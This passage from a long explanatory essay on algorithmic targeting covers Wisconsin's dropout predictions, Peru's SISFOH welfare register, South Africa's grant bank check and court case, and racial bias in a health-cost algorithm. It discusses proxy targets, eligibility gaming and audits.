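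In their 2023 paper *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe studied nearly a decade of the system's data. They found that the system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out.

A system can rank students accurately by risk and still produce many false alarms. In the same year, the news organisation The Markup reported that nearly three quarters of the students whom Wisconsin's system predicted would not graduate on time did graduate on time. About one Wisconsin student in ten fails to graduate on time, compared with more than one in four of those flagged, so the flagged students were at much higher risk than average even though most of them graduated on time. According to an internal state analysis that The Markup obtained, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black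 students than for white students.

To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and his co-authors compared students just on either side of the cut-offs between risk categories. These students have almost the same predicted chance of graduating, but only those on one side get the higher-risk label. If the label leads teachers to give effective help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. This approach, called a regression discontinuity design, can estimate the label's effect without a randomised trial because students so close to the cut-off should otherwise be alike.

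The estimates suggested that the system might have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no positive effect. This does not show that the system failed. The comparison covers students near a cut-off, so it provides little evidence about those with very high scores. It would also miss any benefit that reached students on both sides equally, for instance if a school hired another counsellor because of the lists. Still, after almost ten years of accurate predictions, there was no clear evidence that the system had led more students to graduate.

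One explanation is that the task ended with the prediction. The model predicted graduation, but the formulation didn't specify what help a flagged student should receive. Georgia State's advising scheme, which did raise graduation rates, included an action.

### What a student's school already revealed

Perdomo and his co-authors also asked whether schools need individual scores to direct help. They proposed a simpler rule that uses only information about students' surroundings, such as their school and district. They argue that this rule can target help just as efficiently, even if individual scores are very accurate and effective help exists.

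A hypothetical district with four schools of 200 students each shows how this is possible. The dropout rate is 30 per cent at the first school and 5 per cent at each of the other three. A model also detects differences within schools. At the first school, half of the students have a 35 per cent risk of dropping out and half have a 25 per cent risk. At each of the other schools, half have a 6 per cent risk and half have a 4 per cent risk.

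The model predicts the risk of every group correctly. But if the district can help 200 students, the model's list contains exactly the students of the first school, because even the lower-risk half there is at far greater risk than anyone elsewhere. A clerk with a table of past graduation rates could produce the same list, which includes 60 of the 90 students who would otherwise drop out.

The result depends on how unequal the schools are. If all four had the same average dropout rate, the table would be useless and only the model could find the students at greater risk. Ali Shirali, Abebe and Hardt examined this condition in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, a 2024 paper. In their theoretical model, individual predictions do better than averages for units such as schools or neighbourhoods only when inequality between the units is low and the budget for help is high.

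School-level targeting misses people too. In the invented district, 30 future dropouts attend the three better schools, and neither list includes them. A teacher choosing five students for a mentoring scheme also cannot use the school's average, because it is the same for every student in the class. An individual score might help there, although the teacher may already know more about the students than the score captures.

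More seriously, the task "find the at-risk student" can present a school's problem as a problem with its students. Suppose the first school has no permanent mathematics teacher and one counsellor for all 200 students. The model can learn that attending this school raises a student's risk. But its output is a list of 200 names, each with a high score, and the natural response is to work on the students one by one. Hiring a teacher might keep more of them in school, but the formulation has no variable for what the school lacks, and a model trained on past outcomes cannot estimate the effect of a teacher the school has never employed.

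The state could have asked which additional resource would raise graduation most at each school. This would be harder to answer because it requires evidence about the effects of several kinds of spending. It would also produce a different kind of answer, addressed to the legislature and the school board that control the budget.

### When effects are too hard to estimate

Measuring treatment effects accurately enough to rank people is difficult, so risk may still be the better practical guide. Sharma and Wilder tested this with five randomised trials of large grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

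They first looked at whether people at higher risk gained more. In most of the trials, higher-risk people did gain more on average, unlike the deprived households in Kenya. But many people at the same level of risk had very different gains, so risk was only a rough guide to who would benefit.

Sharma and Wilder then compared targeting people by risk with targeting them by treatment effect. To represent very good estimates of the effects, they let the model see part of the outcomes in advance. With these estimates, targeting by effect did substantially better. The advantage usually remained when they gave more weight to people at higher risk, and when they used a measure that multiplies everyone's welfare together and so penalises leaving anyone very badly off.

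They also simulated the flawed records an agency would have if it could not run a trial. They deleted the people who seemed to have gained most from the treated group, and those who seemed to have least to gain from the untreated group, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. Even when this bias was fairly severe, targeting by effect often still did better than targeting by risk, provided the estimates would have been reliable without the bias. This is possible because estimates that are too low for everyone can still put people in roughly the right order.

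The condition about reliable estimates is hard to meet. No agency can see outcomes in advance, and the traits recorded in most of the five trials were not enough to predict individual effects accurately. The simulated advantage therefore indicates what agencies might gain from better data, but they should not expect to achieve it with the data they have today. Even the Kenyan trial, which was unusually large, left doubt about whether the poorest households gained less.

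If an agency has a large trial and traits that clearly separate people who respond from people who do not, it should rank people by the estimated effect of the help, with whatever extra weight it wants to give the worst-off. Otherwise, risk is often a sensible starting point if there is some reason to think the help works for people at high risk. Ranking by risk is hardest to defend when the programme cannot affect the cause of the risk, as with Ana's tutoring.

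### Better predictions or more places?

Both approaches take the number of places as fixed and try to fill them well. An agency could instead spend its money on more places. Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Perdomo compared these options in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), using a mathematical model and data on long-term unemployment in Germany. They asked whether a small improvement in prediction or a small increase in capacity adds more to the share of the worst-off people whom a programme reaches, and how much each adds.

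The comparison uses an imaginary city of 100,000 people, which has 10,000 places and aims to help the 10,000 people who are worst off. True need and the model's score both follow a normal distribution, and the model explains a share R² of the variation in need. The table shows how many of those 10,000 people receive a place at the start, after R² rises by 0.05, or after the city adds 5,000 places.

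| Initial R² | Worst-off people reached | With R² higher by 0.05 | With 5,000 more places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,820 | 1,500 |
| 0.20 | 2,930 | 3,240 | 3,910 |
| 0.95 | 8,430 | 10,000 | 9,680 |

When R² is zero, the programme picks people at random, and even a weak model would reach more of the worst-off than the extra places would. At 0.20, which is more typical of social prediction, the extra places reach 980 more people and the better model only 310. The city would have to raise R² from 0.20 to about 0.36 to match the extra places. Improving the model becomes the better option again only when the model is already nearly perfect. Fischer-Abaigar and his co-authors found the same general pattern, with small improvements to a model most valuable at the two extremes.

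An agency has to compare costs as well as benefits. At an R² of 0.20, the improved model does as much as adding about 1,500 places. If each place costs $200 a year, the improvement is worth buying if it costs less than about $300,000 a year. A city that can improve its model cheaply by adding a data set it already owns should do so. If the improvement requires an expensive new survey, the city may do better to spend the money on places or on larger payments, which mattered more than refined selection in the 34-country cash study.

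A programme cannot always expand, and expanding an ineffective one does little good. The table counts a worst-off person as reached whether or not the programme helps them. If Wisconsin's schools had no effective help to offer, neither a more accurate score nor a longer list of students would have produced more graduates. Such a school would benefit more from an evaluation comparing different kinds of help than from improving the model further.

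## Eligibility systems in Peru and South Africa

In Kenya, researchers could check a ranking of households against what those households consumed. Officials who run a national welfare system can rarely do this. They usually have only the applicant's classification, and once enough programmes depend on it, "poor" can come to mean whatever the system classifies as poor. This happened in Peru over years of ordinary administration. In South Africa, a similar substitution led to a court case in which a judge had to decide whether all money paid into a bank account counts as income.

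### How a Peruvian household becomes "not poor"

Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, classifies households as "very poor", "poor" or "not poor". *AI public value creation* (Cordella and Gualdi, 2026) uses SISFOH to study how algorithms change public administration. It calls SISFOH an AI system, although IJNet's *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program* describes it as a proxy means test. Whether SISFOH counts as AI matters little here, because its effects come mainly from how many decisions depend on its classifications.

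The first step is to record living conditions as data. *AI drifting and converting emergency policies* (Gualdi and Ong, 2025) lists salary, electricity consumption, and whether someone has a vehicle or private health insurance among the critical items. These are sensible to record but can mislead. For example, two poor families who share an electricity meter could look like one comfortable household.

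The second step uses the data to assign each family to a class, such as "poor" or "not poor". Because these classes divide a continuous range of poverty at a fixed boundary, a family could be classed as "not poor" and its neighbours as "poor" only because its electricity bill is slightly higher.

In the third step, the class determines what people can receive. More and more ministries and agencies came to rely on SISFOH for programmes including Juntos, which pays cash to poor families, and Pensión 65, which supports older people in extreme poverty. A former minister told Gualdi and Ong that people who wanted welfare "had to stick with SISFOH".

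A hypothetical 78-year-old woman has no income and lives with a son who owns a van but gives her almost nothing. The register lists the van and a steady electricity supply, so the household counts as "not poor" and she cannot get a pension. Every entry in her record is accurate, but the classification is wrong because it assumes that people who live together share what they have.

Journalists at the Peruvian outlet Salud con lupa investigated cases like this and found that SISFOH assesses whole households, so it misses older people whose relatives neglect them, especially in cities. Salud con lupa's *The path behind the invisibles project* describes pensioners who learned of their exclusion at the bank, from the words "No deposit. Check your status." The Pulitzer Center, which supported the investigation, says thousands of very poor older people were wrongly removed from Pensión 65.

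Days after the journalists published their findings, the responsible ministry created a procedure for handling alerts about altered, incomplete or false data. This should help a pensioner whose record lists a van that nobody in her household owns, but not the woman in the example, who has no false entry to report.

### What happens to the argument about who deserves help

Cordella and Gualdi use a framework by the management scholar Mark Moore, in which public managers balance benefit to the public, political legitimacy and what their organisation can do. They argue that SISFOH changed all three. Officials came to justify decisions by the apparent objectivity of computation. Standard classes narrowed the idea of public benefit to what the state could count. Staff who might once have adapted a decision to an unusual case now had to carry out the system's result.

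Cordella and Gualdi call the outcome "algorithmic public value lock-in". One possible definition of who deserves support becomes part of a technical infrastructure that is hard to revise democratically. Peru's legislators could decide that neglected parents deserve a pension. To act on this, officials would need a way to record neglect, a new rule for classifying it and changes in every programme that uses the old classes. Until then, they can tell the woman of 78 that the same formula applies to everyone, and the dispute shifts from what she is owed to whether her data are correct.

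During the pandemic in 2020, the government offered a one-off payment of 380 soles (about $110) to urban households that SISFOH classed as "poor" or "very poor". But lockdowns had also taken away the livelihoods of many people classed as not poor. A former deputy minister recalled artists, informal workers and people who had lost their jobs: "All these categories needed Bonos [subsidies], but they weren't poor!" The deputy minister recognised their need, but used "poor" only for people whom SISFOH had classified that way.

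State auditors found misallocations affecting nearly 10 per cent of recipients. The government then added payments for groups it had missed. For one of these, it reversed the method. It started with the national identity register, removed everyone who still had a formal job and paid the rest. Coverage eventually became almost universal.

Gualdi and Ong conclude that SISFOH's central role made officials resist any formal change to the policy. They rely on six interviews with former ministers and senior officials, who may have had reasons to describe their choices as constrained. The episode also supports a more favourable view of the register, because the first payment took less than two weeks to design and deliver, and one former minister thought the emergency policy would have been impossible without SISFOH. Togo had no such register and had to begin with the occupations listed on its voter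 roll.

Lock-in was incomplete, because officials left the classes alone but found a way around them when millions of people visibly needed help at once. A pensioner neglected by her family can't exert that kind of pressure. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, a summary of Cordella and Gualdi's study, therefore recommends keeping such systems open to challenge and revision, but does not recommend avoiding them.

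### What South Africa counted as income

South Africa's Constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must realise progressively within its available resources. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R350 a month to unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. It now pays R370, or about $23.

New regulations in April 2022 replaced the unemployment requirement with a test of "insufficient means", defined as receiving no income or financial support. They also lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350 a month and ended paper and in-person applications. Between March and April, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. After a legal challenge, the government raised the threshold to R624, the official food poverty line at the time.

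According to Judge Leonard Twala (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vetted each applicant against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity, and through an automated check with the applicant's bank. If more than R624 had entered the account that month, SASSA refused the grant. When the two checks disagreed, SASSA followed the bank check.

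The regulations call these checks a "proxy means test", but unlike Peru's test, the checks do not estimate consumption. An official only has to look up a name and compare a total with a threshold. The difficulty is in what the total includes, as four invented applicants show.

| Applicant | Paid into the account this month | Regular income | Result of the bank check | Result if only regular income counts |
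|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman whose brother sends money for a funeral | R700 | None | Refused | Eligible |
| A man who collects money from neighbours to buy food in bulk | R1,200 | None | Refused | Eligible |
| A cleaner with a few hours of work a week | R600 | R600 | Approved | Eligible |
| A street vendor who keeps her earnings in cash | None | R2,000 | Approved | Not eligible |

The vendor would also have to leave her earnings off the application form, but the bank check would not detect them. Checking bank deposits can therefore exclude people with no income and include people who have one. The organisations that brought the case also said that the check double-counted payments within a household and ignored fluctuations in income. A cleaner paid twice in one month and not at all in the next would have the same problem as the Universal Credit claimants who received two wages in one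 assessment period.

The databases also caused errors because people stayed on them long after their circumstances had changed. According to a 2021 report that the applicants cited from SALDRU, a South African research unit, the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. The report suggested that 35 per cent of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million, were wrongly rejected.

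The threshold also no longer matches the food poverty line. It has stayed at R624 since August 2022, while the food poverty line has risen to R855, according to allAfrica (2026). A person with a steady income of R700 a month cannot afford enough food but is officially able to support herself. With inflation, fewer people officially have "insufficient means" each year, even if nobody's life improves.

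### Why the High Court struck the rules down

Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, asked the High Court in Pretoria to declare the rules unconstitutional. The National Treasury joined the case to help defend them. It argued that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method could prove income as reliably as a bank check. Without the check, the state would pay people who did not need help, though some people considered it crude. Applicants without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or their chief.

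The Treasury also said that the country could not afford a looser test. If occasional loans and gifts did not count as income, the grant would cost up to R60 billion more a year. (Elsewhere, the judgment gives R60 billion as the grant's new total annual cost.) The government already expected to spend R321.6 billion more than it collected in 2024/25.

Twala accepted that the state may use safeguards, but held that they must be reasonable and serve to keep out people who do not qualify. He read "income" as money received regularly from work or investments, and "financial support" as regular support from the state or from a person with a duty to provide it. Under these definitions, a brother's contribution to a funeral is neither income nor financial support. Twala reasoned that the Constitution places the duty of assistance on the state, so help from a relative does not release the state from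 that duty.

On this reading, the bank check measured the wrong thing. It ignored why money had arrived and whether families shared an account, and SASSA itself had called it blunt and inhumane in its reports. Twala also found it absurd to expect applicants to correct the government's databases. He rejected the online-only rule because many people poor enough to qualify have no smartphone or internet access. Appeals could not correct these errors because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence. The government conceded this last point and agreed that the process needed to be broader.

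Twala did find it legitimate for the application form to ask how people obtained basic necessities and how much money they had received, including gifts, provided that SASSA did not treat every answer as income. The state may collect many facts about a person, but it needs a defensible rule for deciding which of them show that she can support herself.

Twala's most serious finding was that the government had designed the vetting barriers to keep spending down. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. At R370 a month, paying everyone who qualified would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with about R47 billion for the number budgeted. The Treasury denied that the barriers were meant to limit spending, and the gap alone does not prove that they were, since a badly designed fraud check could exclude just as many people by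 accident.

Whatever the intention, the effect was to ration the grant without saying so. A government that can afford only 10.5 million grants could pay everyone less, or publish an order of priority that voters could dispute. Counting a funeral gift as income, by contrast, hides part of the shortfall.

If planners measure need by the number of approved applicants, a stricter test will make need appear to fall. After approvals fell, the Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023/24, and later to R33.6 billion. In court, the government pointed out that the grant had never exceeded its budget. Twala answered that it had stayed within budget because the rules had kept eligible people out.

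Twala left the size of the grant to the government, which has to weigh it against other spending, but said that calling an increase unaffordable was not a sufficient explanation. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the threshold over time.

### The appeal

The government disagreed with the ruling and announced an appeal in *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement*. Twala gave permission to appeal in March 2025 because of the "complexity and seriousness" of the case, according to *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025).

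The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the Treasury now warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. One judge questioned whether it was fair to require an online form from people too poor to own a phone. The applicants told the court that the databases had an error rate of 33 per cent and that 99 per cent of appeals against refusals failed. The appeal failure rate is weak evidence of how many refusals were wrong, because an appeal that repeats the same checks on the same information will nearly always produce the same result.

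The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by early December 2026. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the department has finished its work on a permanent income support policy to succeed the grant, but cannot finalise the policy until the court rules because it is based on the grant's provisions. If the government wins, the disputed definition of income could carry over into the new policy.

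Critics have also asked for a person to be involved in the decision. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that automated checks without human review miss the context of informal livelihoods. Reviewing millions of applications by hand every month would be impractical. Letting refused applicants explain a deposit to an official who can disregard it would be more manageable. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley similarly says in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring to ensure they meet constitutional requirements.

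### When people change their behaviour to qualify

The errors described so far occurred when officials applied a measure to people who had done nothing to influence it. Eligibility rules can also change people's behavior, which is one of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

Indonesia paid unconditional cash transfers in 2005, 2008 and 2013 to compensate households for cuts in fuel subsidies. Pritadrajati found that employment fell by about 2 per cent and formal employment by about 8 per cent in the first year after the later programmes. Recipients became less likely to enter formal jobs, while the number leaving such jobs did not rise significantly. The effects were small and did not last.

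Taking a formal job or earning more did not reduce a household's current payments. But the later rounds ranked households partly by occupation and employment status, and formal work makes income more visible to the government. Pritadrajati suggests that households near the cut-off feared losing future help. In Uruguay, where the rules explicitly tied eligibility to registered earnings, formal employment also fell.

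This could defeat the purpose of a programme if formal work offers a way out of poverty. South Africa's rules might also discourage formal work, since someone who held a registered job for a few months could still be listed in an outdated database. This is only an inference from the design of the rules, and a study like Pritadrajati's would be needed to find out whether South Africans respond this way.

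The Indonesian result can be consistent with a review of seven randomised trials in six countries, which found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage adults from working. If a quarter of all jobs were formal, an 8 per cent fall in formal employment would reduce total employment by only 2 per cent, which would be hard to detect in many trials. The trials also mainly measure what people do once they receive money, and are less informative about what people do to qualify for it. The review is good evidence against the belief that cash makes poor people idle, but it does not show that every eligibility rule is harmless.

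Households also seem to treat different traits differently. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and Sudarno Sumarto describe an experiment with Indonesia's targeting census, which covered 25 million households. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards. Six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference soon faded. Some people apparently hid a television from the interviewer, since television sales did not change. Actual SIM card ownership did not change either.

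It makes sense to buy a television even if it might cost someone a future payment, because a television is useful every day and its effect on the payment is uncertain. Someone choosing between formal and informal work at similar pay has less to lose by taking the informal job to avoid being recorded. An agency should therefore worry less about asking whether people own a television than about using a formal job as a sign of wealth.

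Evidence from Colombia suggests that local officials manipulated eligibility scores. The country's Sisbén index scored households from 0 to 100, and many programmes admitted those at or below a fixed cut-off. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, found far more households just below the cut-off than just above it. Real living standards would not produce such a sharp drop at an administrative boundary. The drop emerged around the time that local officials received the scoring formula, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Officials who knew the formula could work out which answers would give a voter a qualifying score.

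### Does a secret formula help?

Colombia's experience suggests keeping the formula secret from the people who fill in the forms. A machine-learning model with hundreds of variables might have the same effect even without formal secrecy, because few people could predict how a single answer would change the result.

Pritadrajati points out that households that cannot tell which traits matter may stop trying to adjust them, or may become more cautious and avoid any opportunity that might count against them. There is little direct evidence on how people respond to such models. But fewer Indonesian households entered formal jobs, even though they too may not have known exactly how the ranking worked. A vague belief that the government penalises visible income may be enough to change behaviour, and keeping the formula secret does not correct that belief when it is false.

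Secrecy also makes errors harder to contest. The South African rules were harsh but public, so lawyers could quote the definition of "insufficient means", compare R624 with the price of food and ask a judge whether a gift was income. If SASSA had used a confidential score, a refused applicant might have known only that the score was too high. Peru's pensioners were in a similar position at the bank counter, where they received a message to check their status but no explanation of what had changed.

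An agency could withhold the exact weights from interviewers and still tell each refused applicant which recorded facts counted against her and how to correct or explain them. It could also publish how many households score just above and just below each cut-off, so that outsiders can look for the pattern that Camacho and Conover found. Reducing payments gradually as scores rise would make manipulation less rewarding, because a few points would no longer make the difference between the full payment and nothing. Even with these measures, a neglected parent would get no pension if the published rule counts her son's van as hers.

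## Health spending as a stand-in for health need

A judge could see what South Africa's bank check measured because the rules were public. Companies that sell algorithms to hospitals usually keep the details private, so outsiders have to infer what the software predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) was based on unusual access to the scores that a widely used American algorithm gave patients from 2013 to 2015, the data behind those scores and the quantity the algorithm predicted.

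Hospitals used the scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The tools ranked patients by need, on the assumption that the neediest would benefit most. The algorithm used a patient's predicted total medical costs for the year as a stand-in for need.

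### Equal scores, unequal illness

The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, all of them insured. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it.

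At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

The gap arose because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Even insured patients may lack the transport, time off work or childcare they need to get care. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' biases. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black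 doctor.

Even a perfect forecast of costs would reproduce this gap. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $1,500 on each condition of a Black patient. For a White patient and a Black patient with four conditions each, a perfect model predicts $8,000 and $6,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, it admits only the White patient, and a Black patient needs a fifth condition to qualify.

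To see how the gap affected selection, the team simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase shows how large the gap was, but a real algorithm would be unlikely to reach 46.5 per cent, because the simulation relied on illnesses that no one could have known about in advance and never gave a place to a sick White patient below the cut-off.

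### Retraining on other targets

The team then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
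| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none was far behind on the others. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A hospital that compared only the performance figures might have missed this difference and concluded that the choice of target was unimportant.

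After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on data from about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer kept the inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

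### Why accuracy checks missed it

The original algorithm was close to calibrated on cost for both Black and White patients, meaning that its predictions roughly matched actual costs on average. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. Someone checking the algorithm's cost predictions for racial bias would have found very little.

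Even comparing a score with patients' actual illness can miss errors for particular groups if the comparison looks only at the overall average. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, rescaled the commercial score to predict the number of chronic conditions, using synthetic records that the 2019 team had released. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the true average of 1.36. But the score was 0.78 conditions too low for a group of patients with hypertension and many earlier illnesses, who made up about a third of the records, and too high for the healthier groups.

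The underestimated group contained 49 per cent of Black patients' records and 33 per cent of White patients' records. Within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. The audit could find these errors only because the data included a measure of illness. As Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge, an audit that checks a score against the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

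Pursuing accuracy on the wrong target can make patient selection worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict health costs from the same synthetic records. One used only patients' current health, and the other also used past spending and demographic information. At every programme size they examined, the simpler model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

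Adding inputs, such as a patient's cost last year, generally improves a forecast of cost. But if two patients have the same recorded illnesses, the one who cost more last year may have had easier access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the opposite direction or not at all. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with that input. A developer who compared models with and without such an input by their accuracy on cost could therefore pick the one that was worse at finding sick people.

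Diagnosis counts are also a flawed target because they miss people whose disease hasn't been diagnosed. UK Biobank, a large British health study, tested participants' blood when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 186,449 of these participants, 19 per cent of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range and 62 per cent of those with anaemia had no earlier record of the condition. Among people without a recorded diagnosis, models trained on past diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on the blood tests did.

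In that British sample, non-white participants were more likely than white participants with equally severe anaemia to have the condition on record, so the bias in diagnoses can be in an unexpected direction. If Black Americans with poor access to doctors more often go undiagnosed, a model that predicts recorded conditions will still understate their need, though probably by less than a model that predicts cost.

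### A test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test of discriminant validity, the aspect of construct validity that concerns whether an algorithm predicts something it should not. The analyst first names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the real goal, and an impermissible proxy, such as race. The starting assumption is that the algorithm predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as a permissible outcome. The algorithm passes only if the data give strong evidence against this assumption.

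The comparison is relative because race correlates with opportunity, so even a sound model may predict race to some extent. The procedure uses data from a separate set of people to convert the algorithm's score into a probability for each outcome. It then calculates how wrong each probability was for each person and tests whether the errors are reliably larger for the impermissible proxy. If there are several permissible outcomes, it ranks each person's errors.

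Coston applied the test to a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would earn above-median first-year grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 46 per cent of people and better than all three for only 2 per cent. It did not pass for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91 per cent. A version trained to hide race from its predictions did not pass either.

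The 91 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. An uninformative score would still give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white. The test penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. That penalty would be 0.07 for a white student, compared with 0.69 for an outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, such as having above-median grades. Race could therefore look like the best-predicted outcome for most people even if the score revealed nothing about it.

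This model is still a concern. It scores a white student higher than a non-white student 89 per cent of the time, but scores a student with above-median first-year grades higher than one without them only 63 per cent of the time. This comparison does not depend on how many students are white.

Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small. Passing is also limited evidence, because a model meant to predict crime could pass by predicting arrests better than race, even though arrests are a poor measure of crime.

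The analyst also has to choose the right comparison. If someone had tested the hospital algorithm with high cost as the permissible outcome and race as the impermissible one, it might well have passed, because it predicted cost well. To catch the error, they would have had to name illness as the permissible outcome and high cost as the impermissible one. They would have to suspect the problem already to choose that comparison, so the test is most useful for checking a suspicion someone has already stated.

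### The case for predicting cost

In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

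There were good reasons to predict cost. Insurance claims record it for every insured patient in the same unit, whereas illness has no single measure. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Contracts also made many hospitals bear part of the financial risk of treating patients, and reducing spending was one purpose of the care programmes. For an insurer setting next year's budget, expected cost is the right target, even if the pattern of spending is unjust.

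Even a hospital that wants its programme only to save money has a reason to consider predicting avoidable costs instead of total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. In the retraining experiment, the model trained to predict avoidable costs found more of those costs than the total-cost model did, and it also selected more Black patients. The hospital would still need evidence that its programme could prevent the avoidable costs.

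Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the company also said the score was only one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In the hospital studied, this safeguard did little to raise the share of Black patients among those enrolled, which was 19.2 per cent. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 per cent.

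Since then, guidance and regulation have focused more on what an algorithm is for. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells organisations to begin any check for bias by defining the problem the algorithm is meant to solve. Fierce Healthcare reported that a 2024 federal rule against discrimination in health care covered tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, including those used by insurers. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that the rule held the organisation using a tool responsible, regardless of the developer's liability.

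It makes sense to hold the tool's user responsible, because a cost forecast that is harmless in budgeting can be discriminatory when used to decide who gets a nurse. But a hospital can meet that responsibility only if the developer tells it what the tool predicts.

The model predicted cost accurately, but the mistake was to treat saving money and helping the sickest patients as one goal. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the algorithm's stated purpose was to identify complex health needs, while the company defended it as a forecast of cost. If the developer and the hospital had written down both goals, they would have had to decide how much saving to give up for each additional sick patient they reached. The developer could have discovered the conflict earlier, because it already had the records it later used to repeat the researchers' analysis.

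## Who chooses the problem: teenage pregnancy in Salta and welfare checks in Amsterdam

The American hospitals were trying to find patients who need extra care, a task few people would object to, but they used a poor target for it. Sometimes the task itself is disputed. In 2018 the Argentine province of Salta announced a system for predicting which girls would become pregnant, after almost no public scrutiny. Amsterdam spent years on an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, tested it for bias and consulted people who lived on benefits. Critics of both projects said the governments were working on the wrong problem.

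### Predicting pregnancy in Salta

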